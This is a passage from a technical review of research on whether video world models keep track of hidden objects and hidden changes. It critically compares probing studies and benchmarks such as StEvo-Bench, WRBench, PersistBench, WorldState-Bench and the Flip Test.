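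V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both fail with the moving box, where the ball moves while hidden. In Piaget's account, this is the last kind of movement that infants learn to follow. But each row is based on only 30 scenes, the videos had a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained for, and Xie and Alanwar cannot explain why the last value is so far below zero.

### Running a diffusion model backward

Xie and Alanwar did not test diffusion models, which are harder to examine because their internal states normally arise while they generate a video of their own. To study how such a model represents a real clip, researchers need the states it would have passed through if it had generated that clip.

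Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, recover these states approximately by running the model in reverse. The models they study generate a video by starting from noise at time 0 and following a learned velocity $v_\theta$ until they reach a clean video at time 1. Without any added randomness, each clean video lies at the end of a single path. Starting from a real clip, one can therefore step back along the path:

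$$Z_{t-h} \approx Z_t - h\, v_\theta(Z_t, t)$$

Here $Z_t$ is a compressed version of the video at time $t$, and $h$ is the step size. The formula is approximate because an exact reversal would use the velocity at the earlier point, which is not yet known. The accumulated error shrinks in proportion to the step size. To check the reversal, Esmati and colleagues ran the model forward again from the resulting noise and recovered the original clip with minor flaws.

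Classifiers trained on the internal states of one model, WAN-1.3B, labeled single clips as possible or impossible with 82% accuracy with 100 steps, but only 57% with 20 steps. Even with 20 steps, the model could still regenerate the clip with only a mild loss of quality.

The main comparison averages accuracy on IntPhys and InfLevel over all of a model's layers. WAN-1.3B reached 81.27%, while V-JEPA 2 ViT-L reached 71.36%. Two other video generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also did better than V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. This is surprising because video generators are not trained to judge whether a video is possible.

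However, averaging over layers puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found that linear classifiers on V-JEPA 2's features score near chance on IntPhys for the first third of the layers, then rise to between 85 and 95%. The best layer of WAN-1.3B, the diffusion model, reached 88.9%. The two studies used different procedures, but they give little reason to think that WAN-1.3B's best layer contains more information about physics than V-JEPA 2's.

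The ranking also depends on the classifier. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* counts a scene in IntPhys 2 as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. With a linear classifier, the generator LTX-Video got 49.7% of scenes right and V-JEPA 2 got 38.6%. With a classifier that could relate different moments in the clip, V-JEPA 2 got 66.0% and LTX-Video got 48.4%. The test set had only 51 scenes, so these figures are rough. When Esmati and colleagues tested models on IntPhys 2, every model scored between about 55% and 68% on single clips, and the diffusion models did about as well as the others.

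Esmati and colleagues also trained a classifier on the compressed video before it entered the diffusion model, and it did no better than guessing. They conclude that the diffusion model itself builds the information about physics. That is probably right, but the failure on IntPhys was predictable, because a linear classifier adds up a contribution from each part of the clip, and the benchmark's four-clip design makes such sums useless. The success of classifiers trained on the model's internal states does show that the diffusion model combines information from different moments.

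In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) used a simpler method on CogVideoX-2B. They added random noise to a video and ran the model on it once, instead of following a path backward. Their videos came from seven generators, and people had rated each one for physical plausibility. Within a single generator's videos, a classifier ranked a random plausible video above a random implausible one between 53 and 71% of the time. When they trained it on one generator's videos and tested it on another's, the average was 54%. Esmati and colleagues argue that random noise moves the model off the path that leads to the clip, which would weaken the signal. The two studies used such different videos that comparing their results cannot show whether this explanation is right.

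As with the counting model, the layers that are easiest to read are not the ones that most affect the output. In WAN-1.3B, classifiers did best in the 22nd of 30 blocks of layers, but adding noise to the first few blocks reduced the plausibility of the model's videos the most. Esmati and colleagues measured that reduction with their own classifiers, so any bias in the classifiers also affects this result.

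### Why plausibility is not location

Suppose two balls roll behind a screen, and when the screen drops there is only one. A classifier can label the clip impossible by counting the balls, without any information about where either one was while hidden. The label also carries at most one bit of information, while specifying which of 100 places a ball is in takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

The classifiers that Esmati and colleagues trained have a further advantage over the belief probe. The diffusion model receives the whole clip, including the reveal, so the classifiers can succeed if its features reflect a mismatch between the beginning and end. The belief probe requires a prediction for a region the model has not received. Esmati and colleagues also average the features over the whole clip before training the classifiers, which discards information about where in the picture and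 when in the clip the features came from.

Diffusion models do represent the location of a visible object. In another experiment, Esmati and colleagues used simple animations of a ball flying in an arc. They could predict the ball's starting position from the internal states of a single layer, accounting for at least 99% of the variation in all three models. For starting speed, they accounted for 88% of the variation in WAN-1.3B and about 99% in the other two. The ball was in plain view, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would keep track of it behind a screen.

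*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* provides more direct evidence that plausibility and motion are separate in V-JEPA 2. The researchers animated a ball moving in eight directions at seven speeds and trained classifiers on each layer of the encoder. They could read the ball's speed from the first layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. Classifiers began to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips at the same depth, which might suggest that the model uses the direction of motion to judge whether an event is possible.

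In ViT-L, the features that carry direction overlapped with those that carry plausibility by only 7 to 13% in most layers, as expected for two random sets of the same size. The two abilities still seem to rely on some of the same processing. When the researchers stopped part of the encoder from relating moments close together in time, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, and the share of variation in direction that a classifier could account for fell from 97% to 83%. Recognition of still images dropped only slightly. Because the features overlap so little, a high plausibility score is weak evidence that a model represents an object's path, even for an object in full view like the ball in these animations.

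## Do generated worlds go on changing while they are out of view?

The belief probe only required a ball to keep rolling. Ice melts, a bath fills and a fuse burns down whether or not a camera is pointing at them. A video generator used as a world model should show the result when the camera returns. In 2026 several groups tested this by having generators start a process, hide it partway through, and reveal it again.

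Suppose the camera turns away from a jug that is pouring water into a glass, and turns back three seconds later.

| What the camera finds | A glass is there | It is the same glass | The water has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare table | No | | |
| A wider glass, nearly full | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same glass at the old level | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same glass at a higher level | Yes | Yes | Yes |

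Persistence means that an object still exists and keeps its identity and appearance while it is out of view, and hidden change means that its state advances during that time. A system could achieve persistence by storing its last picture of the glass and showing it again, similar to how copying the last view did well for the stationary ball in Xie and Alanwar's tests. This system would also pass any memory test in which nothing happens during the gap. To show a higher water level when the glass reappears, it would also need something like the motion step of the belief update.

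A glass of water in a generated video has no true water level to check against, because the model generates the scene as it goes. Researchers have therefore either judged only the direction of change or started from a real recording that shows what happened next.

### Hiding a process partway through

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) judged the direction of change while a scene was out of view. Each of the 225 tasks in their benchmark, StEvo-Bench, has a starting picture and a prompt that starts a process and then hides it. The processes include dominoes falling after a hand tips the first in the row, butter melting on a stove, a mattress deflating and a silkworm eating a leaf. To hide the process, someone may hold cardboard in front of the camera, drop a curtain or switch off the lights. Models that accept a camera path receive one that turns away and comes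 back, such as 30 steps right and then 30 steps left.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a multimodal language model, first checks whether the action in each clip started the process and whether the object was completely hidden while the process was under way. It then checks whether the expected change continued while the object was hidden (progress), whether anything physically impossible happened (physics), and whether the clip still shows one continuous scene (coherence). Three runs of the progress check must all agree. A clip succeeds only if it passes every check.

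| Rate (%) | Object hidden | Progress | Physics | Coherence | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 81.6 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.4 | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | 84.7 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunyuan WorldPlay | 55.4 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
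| LingBot-World | 35.6 | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | 90.6 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

The first five models work from a picture and text, and the last four also take camera instructions. None succeeded in more than 8.7% of clips. Most often, the process stopped once it was out of view. In one Veo 3 clip, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went off. In another, a rectangular sponge was round when it reappeared.

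Ma and colleagues also had Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generate the processes in full view. Progress rose from 17.4% when the process was hidden to 84.6% when it was visible, and success rose from 12.4% to 46.2%. The models can therefore show a mattress deflating, so an inability to generate such processes does not fully explain their failures when the process is hidden.

The comparison lacks a control for the extra event that the cardboard adds to the same short clip. That addition alone might keep the model from showing the mattress deflate. A control prompt could have someone hold up the cardboard beside the mattress without covering it, much as the infant researchers moved the box out of the rotating screen's path.

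The 12.4% does not match the 8.7% and 8.1% in the table, although it is supposed to be an average over the same two models. The rates may be calculated over different sets of clips. CogVideoX's 0.5% is one clip in about 200, but it hid the object in only about 50 of 225 tasks, so the table's success rates must cover nearly all clips, including those in which nothing was hidden. Veo 3 hid the object in 81.6% of clips and carried out the action in 88.0%, so it did both in between 70 and 82%. Its success rate over those clips alone would be between 10.7 and 12.5%. The table's rates are the right ones for comparing models, and the 12.4% is comparable only with the 46.2% for full view.

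The models with camera control mostly froze the scene as the camera turned. When they did produce change, they tended not to follow the camera instructions. In one case, the instruction was to keep turning right during a rocket launch, but the camera tilted up to follow the rocket. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because developers get videos with varied camera paths largely by rendering scenes in which nothing moves. A model trained on such videos could learn that things stay still whenever the camera moves.

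VMem, a model that retrieves earlier views from a memory, could not be scored because its output was too damaged during camera turns. When the camera came back, the model reproduced the opening frame almost exactly, but the process had not advanced while out of view.

### Scoring only what comes back

A clip can end with the wrong picture without testing whether the model keeps track of events out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that is about to jump onto a bed as the camera turns away. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. But some models never turn the camera, and others move the cat along with the camera so that it stays in the picture. Neither clip shows whether the model tracks a hidden cat. And if the cat comes back as a smear, nobody can tell whether it is on the bed.

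Their benchmark, WRBench, therefore scores the outcome only if the target was hidden, came back into view, and is clear enough to judge. One language model checks these conditions, then a different one scores the clip. Of 9,600 videos from 23 models, 2,073 (about 22%) qualified. The rate was 73% for GEN3C, which builds a 3D record from earlier footage and projects it into the new view. It was 3.3% for Kling 2.6, which received only text and usually kept the target in the frame.

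The scoring model answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the event, and the score is the average probability it gives to the right answers. If the cat should end up on the bed, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that it is on the bed and 0.4 that it is still on the floor, the clip scores $(0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65$. Because a clip can get a partial score like this, an average of 0.65 across clips does not mean that 65% of them ended correctly.

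Of the five models whose targets came back most often, four scored between 0.60 and 0.66 for the target's state on its return, and the fifth, HyDRA, scored 0.445. Lu and colleagues conclude that current models bring a target back in the state it was in when it went out of view. In their example clips, a cup that should have been knocked over comes back upright, and a person who should have sat down is still standing.

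The averages support the conclusion less well than the clips do. The benchmark crosses two features of an event, whether the object moves somewhere else and whether its own state changes, as when someone folds a blanket. These are the scores for state after the return:

| | State stays the same | State changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Object stays in place** | 0.618 | 0.547 |
| **Object moves** | 0.668 | 0.603 |

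The score in the top left cell, where the old state is still the right one, is lower than the score for objects that move. If the main problem were that models resume from where they left off, the top left score should be the highest by a wide margin. Something else must be lowering the scores, such as mistakes the model made before the object left the frame, or uncertainty in the scoring model.

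In 14 of the 23 models, the state score was also higher after the return than while the target was in view. The two averages cover different clips and different questions, so this doesn't show that hiding an object helps. But it does mean that a score of 0.62 alone isn't evidence that hiding an object lowers the score. StEvo-Bench's comparison with full view is better evidence of such an effect.

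In-place changes seem especially hard. They lowered the score for returned state by 0.068 on average (p < 0.001). GEN3C scored 0.711 when the object moved and 0.559 when it changed in place. Lu and colleagues explain that a record of where surfaces were cannot show a fold that the camera never recorded. In-place changes also lowered the score for spatial relations by 0.114 while the target was visible, so being hidden does not account for all of the difficulty.

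Larger models did not score higher in tests by Lu and colleagues. For Wan 2.1 with camera control, the score for returned state fell from 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 with 14 billion. But only 13.8% of the smaller model's clips and 18.2% of the larger one's qualified for scoring. LingBot-World's 30 scored clips were 6.0% of its total, which implies 500 clips. If the Wan models also made 500 each, the comparison is between about 69 clips and 91. The target returned more often in the larger model's clips, so its scored clips may have included harder scenes. For Wan 2.2, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.649 with the larger version. These results don't suggest that larger models handle hidden change better, but the evidence is too limited to show that they handle it worse.

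### Comparing with a real recording

*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators using 196 clips rendered in a game engine and 164 filmed ones. In each, the camera pans away from a change in progress, such as ink spreading in water, and then pans back. The generator receives the first frame, a description and, if it accepts one, the camera path. The original clip shows how far the ink had spread by the time the camera returned, so the correct outcome is known.

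In a breakdown covering eight of the ten models, every model's frames matched the real ones less closely after the object came back into view than before it left. The drop was largest for LingBot-World, at 5.2 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, or more than three times the squared error. Some of this would probably happen even if the object were never hidden, since errors build up over a generated video and the camera drifts from its path. A fair measure of forgetting would need clips of the same length in which the object stays in view.

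The benchmark's main memory score is simpler. Software that finds objects from a text description searches each frame after the return. The score is the software's average confidence across those frames, with zero for any frame where it finds nothing. Hunyuan WorldPlay scored highest, at 0.582. The score measures whether an object of the right kind appears, regardless of its state.

A higher score does not necessarily mean better memory. In one experiment, the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 scored 0.21 when it received the first frame and 0.53 when it received only the text and the camera path. Without the first frame, it had never been shown the object and so had no particular one to remember. The frames it generated in that case were much less like the real ones, but they contained an object that the software could recognize.

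A model can also score well by keeping the camera still. LTX-Video, which takes no camera path as input, barely moved the camera and scored 0.330, more than several models that turned away as instructed. It also had the highest score on questions about continuity of memory. Stable Virtual Camera was designed to show static scenes from new angles. On 80 clips with at least 90 degrees of camera rotation, it followed the camera path most closely of the eight models tested, but its memory score was 0.012.

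Chen and colleagues then sorted LingBot-World's failures by type. The object vanished in 100 of the 360 clips and changed identity in 132, including about half of the filmed clips. They counted the state as reset in only seven, though they might not have counted a process that merely paused. The model often failed to preserve the object itself, which it must do before it can advance the object's state.

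Once an ordinary camera turns away from an object, it no longer records what the object does, so *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) uses 360-degree video, which captures every direction at once. The researchers cut two ordinary clips from each video. In one, the camera shows an object for a median of 2.6 seconds and then turns away for about as long. In the other, the camera follows the object throughout. The model receives the first clip and has to produce the second, so the researchers can check where it puts the object at every moment, including while the object is out of view in the first clip.

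Their benchmark, PersistBench, contains 2,000 such pairs, half of them with moving objects. It scores three things separately. Existence is the share of frames in which tracking software can still follow the object and a language model recognizes it. Appearance is the similarity between the features of the generated object and those of the real one. For motion, the score in each frame is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{A}}\right),$$

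where $d$ is the distance between the predicted and real positions in the picture, and $A$ is the object's average area. An error as large as the object itself, measured by $\sqrt{A}$, gives 37%, and an error half that size gives 61%.

These are the results for moving objects in four of the 12 models, with the score while the object was in the input's view in brackets:

| Score (%) | Existence | Motion | Appearance |
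|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 87.1 (96.1) | 64.6 (88.5) | 72.3 (90.9) |
| TrajectoryCrafter | 77.8 (99.7) | 56.5 (97.0) | 66.7 (94.2) |
| Argus | 62.4 (99.0) | 59.9 (95.2) | 49.3 (85.2) |
| 4DGT | 3.9 (96.2) | 61.1 (91.3) | 24.0 (80.0) |

GEN3C usually kept the object but often put it in the wrong place. Its motion score corresponds to a constant error of 0.44 times the object's size while the object was hidden, and 0.12 times while it was in view. 4DGT almost always lost the object, yet its motion score is close to GEN3C's. This is possible because He and colleagues average the motion score only over frames in which the tracker still finds something, so the score means little without the existence score.

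Across models, existence scores correlated strongly with appearance scores (0.93) but only weakly with motion scores (0.34). This supports treating persistence and hidden change as different abilities. However, leaving out the frames with no object makes the two look more independent. When the researchers gave those frames a motion score of zero, the rank correlation between existence and motion rose from 0.34 to 0.69.

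The real recording also shows only one of the things that could have happened. A cyclist who has left the frame may brake or turn, and a model that predicted a straight path would lose points for a reasonable guess. Unpredictable motion can't explain errors on objects that stay still, but GEN3C's motion score for them still fell from 87.0% to 76.8% when they were out of view. For moving objects, it fell by 24 points. The extra 14 points could come from a failure to move the objects forward or from motion that nobody could have predicted.

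GEN3C had the highest existence score for moving objects among the four models in the table, but it made no progress in StEvo-Bench. The tests differ, since PersistBench supplies real footage of the object in motion and StEvo-Bench supplies a single picture and a description. Still, one would expect this contrast from a model that relies on a stored 3D record, because the record helps it put the object back but contains nothing about what the object has done since it was last in view.

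### Judges that err and prompts that fail

Most of these results depend on a language model to judge the video. *World Observer* (2026) argues that such a model can tell whether a reappearance looks natural, but cannot verify where the object went while it was hidden. This is a serious problem for a street full of cars, where many arrangements look natural but only one follows from what came before. It matters less for the glass of water, where the model only has to check that the level rose, and for MemoBench, which uses a language model but also compares frames with real footage.

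People do not agree much about these clips either. Ma and colleagues had three people label 180 of their videos. On progress, the automatic judge agreed with a person 79.5% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. Progress is rare, so always answering "no" would also match people's labels often. On a measure that gives equal weight to the clips a person marked "yes" and those marked "no", the judge scored 0.64 and people scored 0.62, where guessing gives 0.50.

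With agreement this low, a difference of a few points between two models means little. Judging errors are less likely to explain the drop from 84.6% to 17.4%. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes whether or not the process is hidden, those mistakes should shrink the gap. They could create such a gap only if the judge were much more likely to overlook progress across an interruption.

One of the judge's instructions may penalize correct clips. Under it, the judge should fail a clip for incoherence if an object's state jumps without a visible transition, such as when an ice cube is suddenly fully melted. Ice that had melted behind a curtain could look the same. The instructions also allow ordinary reveals, so the judge may not apply the rule this way. Any such mistakes would lower the success rate but not the progress rate, which comes from a separate question.

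For WRBench, Lu and colleagues asked people which of two clips had the better outcome after the object came back into view. The automatic score ranked the other clip higher in only eight of 136 pairs. This suggests that the score is reliable for large differences in state, but the comparison does not test whether the people or the scoring model had the object's true position right.

A different error occurs when a prompt fails to hide the object, and researchers handle it in different ways. WRBench leaves such clips out of its score for returned state. That score then covers only clips where the object was hidden, but each model is scored on a different and sometimes tiny set of scenes. *MBench* (2026) also leaves them out of its consistency scores, but lowers the model's overall score for them. In one of its examples, a woman is supposed to leave an office scene and return. In one clip,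 she leaves and comes back looking somewhat different. Another clip looks better, but she never leaves. The penalty stops the second model from gaining because she stayed in view, but the overall score then combines memory with how well the model follows the prompt.

Failure to hide the object can explain some of the low success rates in StEvo-Bench, especially for CogVideoX, which hid it in only 22% of tasks. It cannot explain the results for Genie 3, which hid the object in 85% of clips but had 2.9% progress, or for GEN3C, which hid it in 91% but had zero progress.

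### Could the software around the model be to blame?

An interactive world model may handle users' instructions as separate requests. If the serving software discards the model's internal state between requests, a hidden object could be lost even though the model is able to keep track of it. A test of the finished product would record a memory failure, but the fix would be to change the software rather than retrain the model.

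This could matter for Genie 3, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, but it is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. Chen and colleagues ran ten openly available models on their own machines with the developers' published code, so no remote service was involved in generating the clips. The clips were also only four to five seconds long. CogVideoX, for example, generated 81 frames per clip. In models that generate video in chunks, the developers' code could still drop information from one chunk to the next. Running the same model with its state kept and with its state cleared would test this directly.

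A user who turns the camera back to a filling glass and finds it no fuller has the same problem whether the network lost the state of the scene or never learned how water rises. The distinction matters when judging what the network learned in training, because a network that lost the state may still have learned how water rises.

The closed systems tested in StEvo-Bench (Veo 3, Sora 2 Pro and Genie 3) all date from 2025, so their scores may understate what the best generators can now do. WRBench includes later commercial models such as Wan 2.7 and Kling 2.6, but the target seldom leaves the frame in their clips. Only 6% of Wan 2.7's clips showed a return that could be scored, which is too few to tell whether newer generators have become better at continuing changes that happen out of view.

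## When only a hidden fact changes, does the model's prediction change?

A video generator might correctly keep a locked chest shut when a traveler has no key, but also keep it shut when the traveler has one. This can be tested with a second clip that has the same starting picture but a traveler who has the key. If both clips end the same way, at least one is wrong.

A model that ignores the hidden fact gets exactly one clip right in every such pair. It scores 50% on single clips, but 0% on pairs if a pair counts only when both clips end correctly. A model that picks each ending at random also scores 50% on single clips, but gets 25% of pairs right. Without pairs, a model that ignores the hidden fact can score even higher. If four out of five travelers in a test have no key, a model that always predicts that the chest stays shut is right 80% of the time.

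Now suppose a model uses the hidden fact correctly in a fraction $k$ of pairs and ignores it in the rest. Its single-clip score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2},$$

so its pair score, $k$, equals $2s - 1$. No model with the same single-clip score can do worse on pairs, because each wrong clip spoils only one pair. If errors fell on clips independently, the pair score would be $s^2$, and if they always came two to a pair, it would be $s$. A single-clip score of 66% is therefore compatible with any pair score from 32% to 66%.

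### Telling a video generator the hidden fact

Zhang and colleagues score pairs this way in WorldState-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark that is the source of the chest example. Its 50 cases cover settings from dungeons to fishing trips. In 42 of them, the hidden value determines which object responds to an action, such as whether a stone door rises or a brazier lights. In most of the others, it determines whether a character or animal responds.

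The prompt gives the model the hidden value as text, along with the scene, the action, both branches of the rule, and the consequence of the branch that applies. Each rule is also written as a short program, which determines the required ending before the model generates anything. A multimodal language model then classifies each clip as ending in the required way, in the way required of its paired clip, or unclearly. This second model receives the expected endings but not the hidden value or the rule. Its labels matched the majority judgment of three people on 91% of 102 clips.

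| Score (%) | Single clips correct | Pairs correct | Pairs with different endings | Unclear clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image-to-video generators** | | | | |
| MiniMax-H3 | 66 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 65 | 32 | 38 | 4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 57 | 20 | 26 | 1 |
| LongCat-Video | 47 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| **Interactive world models** | | | | |
| Echo-WM Flash | 57 | 26 | 42 | 12 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 48 | 16 | 38 | 21 |
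| AlayaWorld | 37 | 12 | 28 | 46 |
| FantasyWorld | 34 | 8 | 30 | 41 |
| InSpatio-World | 19 | 2 | 14 | 65 |
| Astra | 11 | 0 | 14 | 81 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 9 | 0 | 4 | 84 |

MiniMax-H3 predicted 66% of single clips correctly but got both clips right in only 16 of the 50 pairs, the lowest pair score that 66% allows. In the other 34 pairs, it gave both clips the same ending. Whenever the endings differed, they differed in the right direction. If the direction had been random, this would happen about once in 65,000 times. The hidden value therefore did affect the model's predictions, but only in about a third of pairs.

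HY-WorldPlay and Astra scored lowest among the interactive models for a different reason. Most of their clips were unclear, either because nothing recognizable happened or because the picture broke down. Clips that don't show whether the chest opens give little evidence about whether the model's prediction depended on the key.

Drawing the ending is part of the difficulty for the better models too. When Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating the required final scene, MiniMax-H3's pair score doubled to 64% and Wan 2.2's rose to 48%, but Echo-WM Flash's fell from 26% to 16%. Without that sentence, MiniMax-H3 also showed the forbidden ending at some point in 72% of its clips, and in none of the 50 pairs did both clips show only the required ending. The prompt describes both endings, so the model may be drawing whatever the text mentions. (Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have separate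 software carry out the rule and leave only the drawing to the model.)

WorldState-Bench supplies the hidden fact in the prompt, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can remember one. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) observes that many memory systems for long videos store what was seen, not a state that depends on every swap of the cups. Failure on WorldState-Bench would not rule out memory either, because a model might make better use of a location it worked out from earlier frames than one stated in the prompt.

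### Light cups and heavy blocks

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) also supports scoring videos in pairs. It contains 319 pairs of prompts for real pictures of roads and robot arms. The prompts in each pair differ in one physical detail, such as how hard a car brakes, and neither states the result. Seedance 2.0 had the highest average on checks of single videos (69.5%) but came third on the paired average (41.8%). HunyuanVideo 1.5 obeyed physics in 64.4% of single videos, but its two videos diverged as physics requires in only 12.2% of pairs.

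The paired average is generous because one of its four parts checks that the background stays the same. A model that returned the same video for both prompts should always pass that part and score 25% overall, and the four openly available models averaged only 27.8%. The outcome score avoids this problem by requiring the two videos to end differently in the right direction. It ranged from 10.7% for HunyuanVideo 1.5 to 45.1% for Grok Imagine.

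Careful checks of single videos still help predict whether the outcome is right. When both videos passed all of these checks, including whether they carried out the prompted action, the outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of 314 cases.

Models did worst when the prompts changed an object's mass, getting 7.4% of outcomes correct. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to what is visible in the first frame, where a light cup and a heavy block can look alike. But the first frame doesn't show how hard a car will brake either, and changes in force and speed had the highest outcome score, at 40.4%. Their other explanation, that models respond to changes with striking visual consequences, fits both results better. The low score for mass is therefore weak evidence that models find hidden properties especially difficult.

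### When the deciding fact is in plain view

A model might ignore the fact that decides an outcome even when nothing hides it. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of nearly identical first frames. In one simulated task, a box sits at the edge of a desk. Its center of mass is 8 to 45 millimeters short of the edge in one picture and the same distance past it in the other, so the box should stay on the desk in the first and fall in the second. Both pictures come with the same prompt, which names the two possible outcomes but not what decides between them.

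The benchmark has 300 pairs, half simulated and half realistic. Most of the realistic frames are edited photographs or synthetic stills, and 59 of the 300 pairs come from filmed events. Luo and colleagues tested 11 models, including general video generators, three of NVIDIA's Cosmos models and two models for robotics. Two language models judged each video, and a pair counted as correct only if both judges rated the outcome correct in both videos.

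The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated pairs right, for an average of 18.3%. Random guessing would score 25%. Models can score lower than this because they usually gave both frames the same outcome, in 72% of the clearly judged realistic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. If they assigned the differing outcomes at random in the other 11% of simulated pairs, they would get half of those right and score about 5.5%. No model scored above 5.3% on the simulated pairs. By contrast, when MiniMax-H3 gave different endings on WorldState-Bench, they were always correct.

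A model can also change its prediction just because the picture changed. To check for this, Luo and colleagues used sets of four frames that differ in equal steps, where only the middle step crosses the point at which the outcome changes. They took the rate at which a model changed its prediction on the middle step and subtracted the rate on the outer steps. For the video models, the difference ranged from −0.07 to +0.07 and was never distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model that answered in words from the same frames, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones.

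An agent that wrote code to measure each picture got 93.3% of the realistic pairs right, so the frames contain the information needed to predict the outcome. The video models could also draw most of the correct outcomes, since Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's average rose to 73.7% when the prompt stated what would happen. (One judge scored this condition instead of two, but that accounts for little of the increase.) The models mainly fail to work out the outcome from the picture.

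None of these facts is hidden, so the Flip Test does not measure memory. But it shows why a low score on a test with hidden facts is hard to interpret, because the model might not have used the fact even if it were visible. Such a test needs a version with nothing hidden for comparison, as StEvo-Bench has for its melting butter and falling dominoes. Judging an overhang also takes finer measurement than knowing whether a cup contains a coin, so a model that fails at the overhang could still get the coin right. Fine measurement doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because when Luo and colleagues moved objects gradually across the tipping point, the predictions of the three video models they tested barely changed, even at the far ends of the range.

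### Changing the fact inside the model

Researchers can alter a model's internal features as if a hidden fact were different, while keeping the picture and prompt the same, then check whether the prediction changes to match. This tests what the prediction depends on, whereas Xie and Alanwar's belief probe only reads the prediction.

Brodjian and colleagues tested this in Rayworld, their simulated world of two discs that move in straight lines at constant speed. An observer looks in along 128 rays, so each frame is a row of 128 brightness values. In a version called "blink", a disc can vanish for 1 to 12 frames while it keeps moving. Signals at the edge of the picture mark the frame before the disc vanishes and its last hidden frame. These show the model when the disc will return, but not where.

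A transformer with about 25 million parameters, trained to predict the next frame, learned to follow the hidden discs. Its average squared error in blink was 1.26 thousandths, against 0.98 for an ideal predictor and 66.0 for always predicting the average frame. That is 0.28 above the ideal, close to the gap of 0.26 for a model trained on discs that never vanish. By a rough estimate from the published blackout rates, a disc returns in about one frame in 15, and a model that could not predict where it would reappear would have an error about 2.4 higher. Training a model to predict frames can therefore be enough for it to follow hidden objects, at least when they move this simply and regularly return.

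Brodjian and colleagues trained probes to recover both discs' positions and velocities from the model's features. In blink, a small neural-network probe accounted for 98% of the variation, compared with 87% when they trained it on features from a model with random weights. In every other version of Rayworld, the random model came within three percentage points of the trained one, so the benefit of training was clearest in blink, where the model had to remember a disc.

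They then moved one disc to a random new position in the simulator, left both velocities alone, and tried three ways of making the same change in the model. One makes the smallest change to the features that moves a linear probe's reading to the new position:

$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\left(s^* - f(z)\right)$$

Here $z$ is the model's features, $f(z)$ is the position and velocity the probe predicts from them, $s^*$ is the new state, $W^{+}$ converts a change in the probe's output into a change in the features, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. The second method adjusts the features in 100 small steps until the neural-network probe outputs the new state. Instead of a probe, the third method uses an inverse map, which is a network trained to predict the model's features from the true state. The network's output replaces the features at one layer.

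The score compares the model's next frame with the simulator's frames for the moved and unmoved disc, using only the rays on which those two frames differ:

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{unmoved}} - d_{\text{moved}}}{d_{\text{unmoved}} + d_{\text{moved}}}$$

Each $d$ is the distance from the model's prediction to one of those frames. A score of +1 means the prediction matches the moved disc, and −1 means it matches the unmoved one. At +0.5, the prediction is three times as far from the unmoved disc as from the moved one.

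| Edit Index | Discs always visible | Blink |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.93 | −0.92 |
| Linear probe | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Neural-network probe | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Inverse map | +0.59 | +0.51 |

Even when the linear probe reads the new position exactly, the predicted frame may not show the disc there. The inverse map works much better. When Brodjian and colleagues passed the features from each layer straight to the model's output, a rough picture of the next frame appeared about a third of the way through the network, the same depth at which the inverse map began to work. They conclude that the inverse map succeeds by writing an approximation of that rough picture, so it probably doesn't change a stored position.

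The blink scores also mostly reflect edits to visible discs. An edit counted only if it changed at least two rays in the next frame, so moving a disc that stayed hidden did not count. Judging by the blackout rates, only about one scored edit in 20 would have involved a disc that was just reappearing.

A single edit does not carry over to later predictions. In 32 cases from the version where discs are always visible, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame but −0.63 on the one after. A transformer uses the earlier frames at every step, and those still show the disc on its old path. To make an edit last, Brodjian and colleagues calculated where the moved disc would have been earlier and had the model regenerate the past frames to match. The edit then persisted as the model continued the video. But this also changes the visible past, so the test no longer changes only a hidden fact. They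 did not report moving a disc during a blackout and checking where it reappeared.

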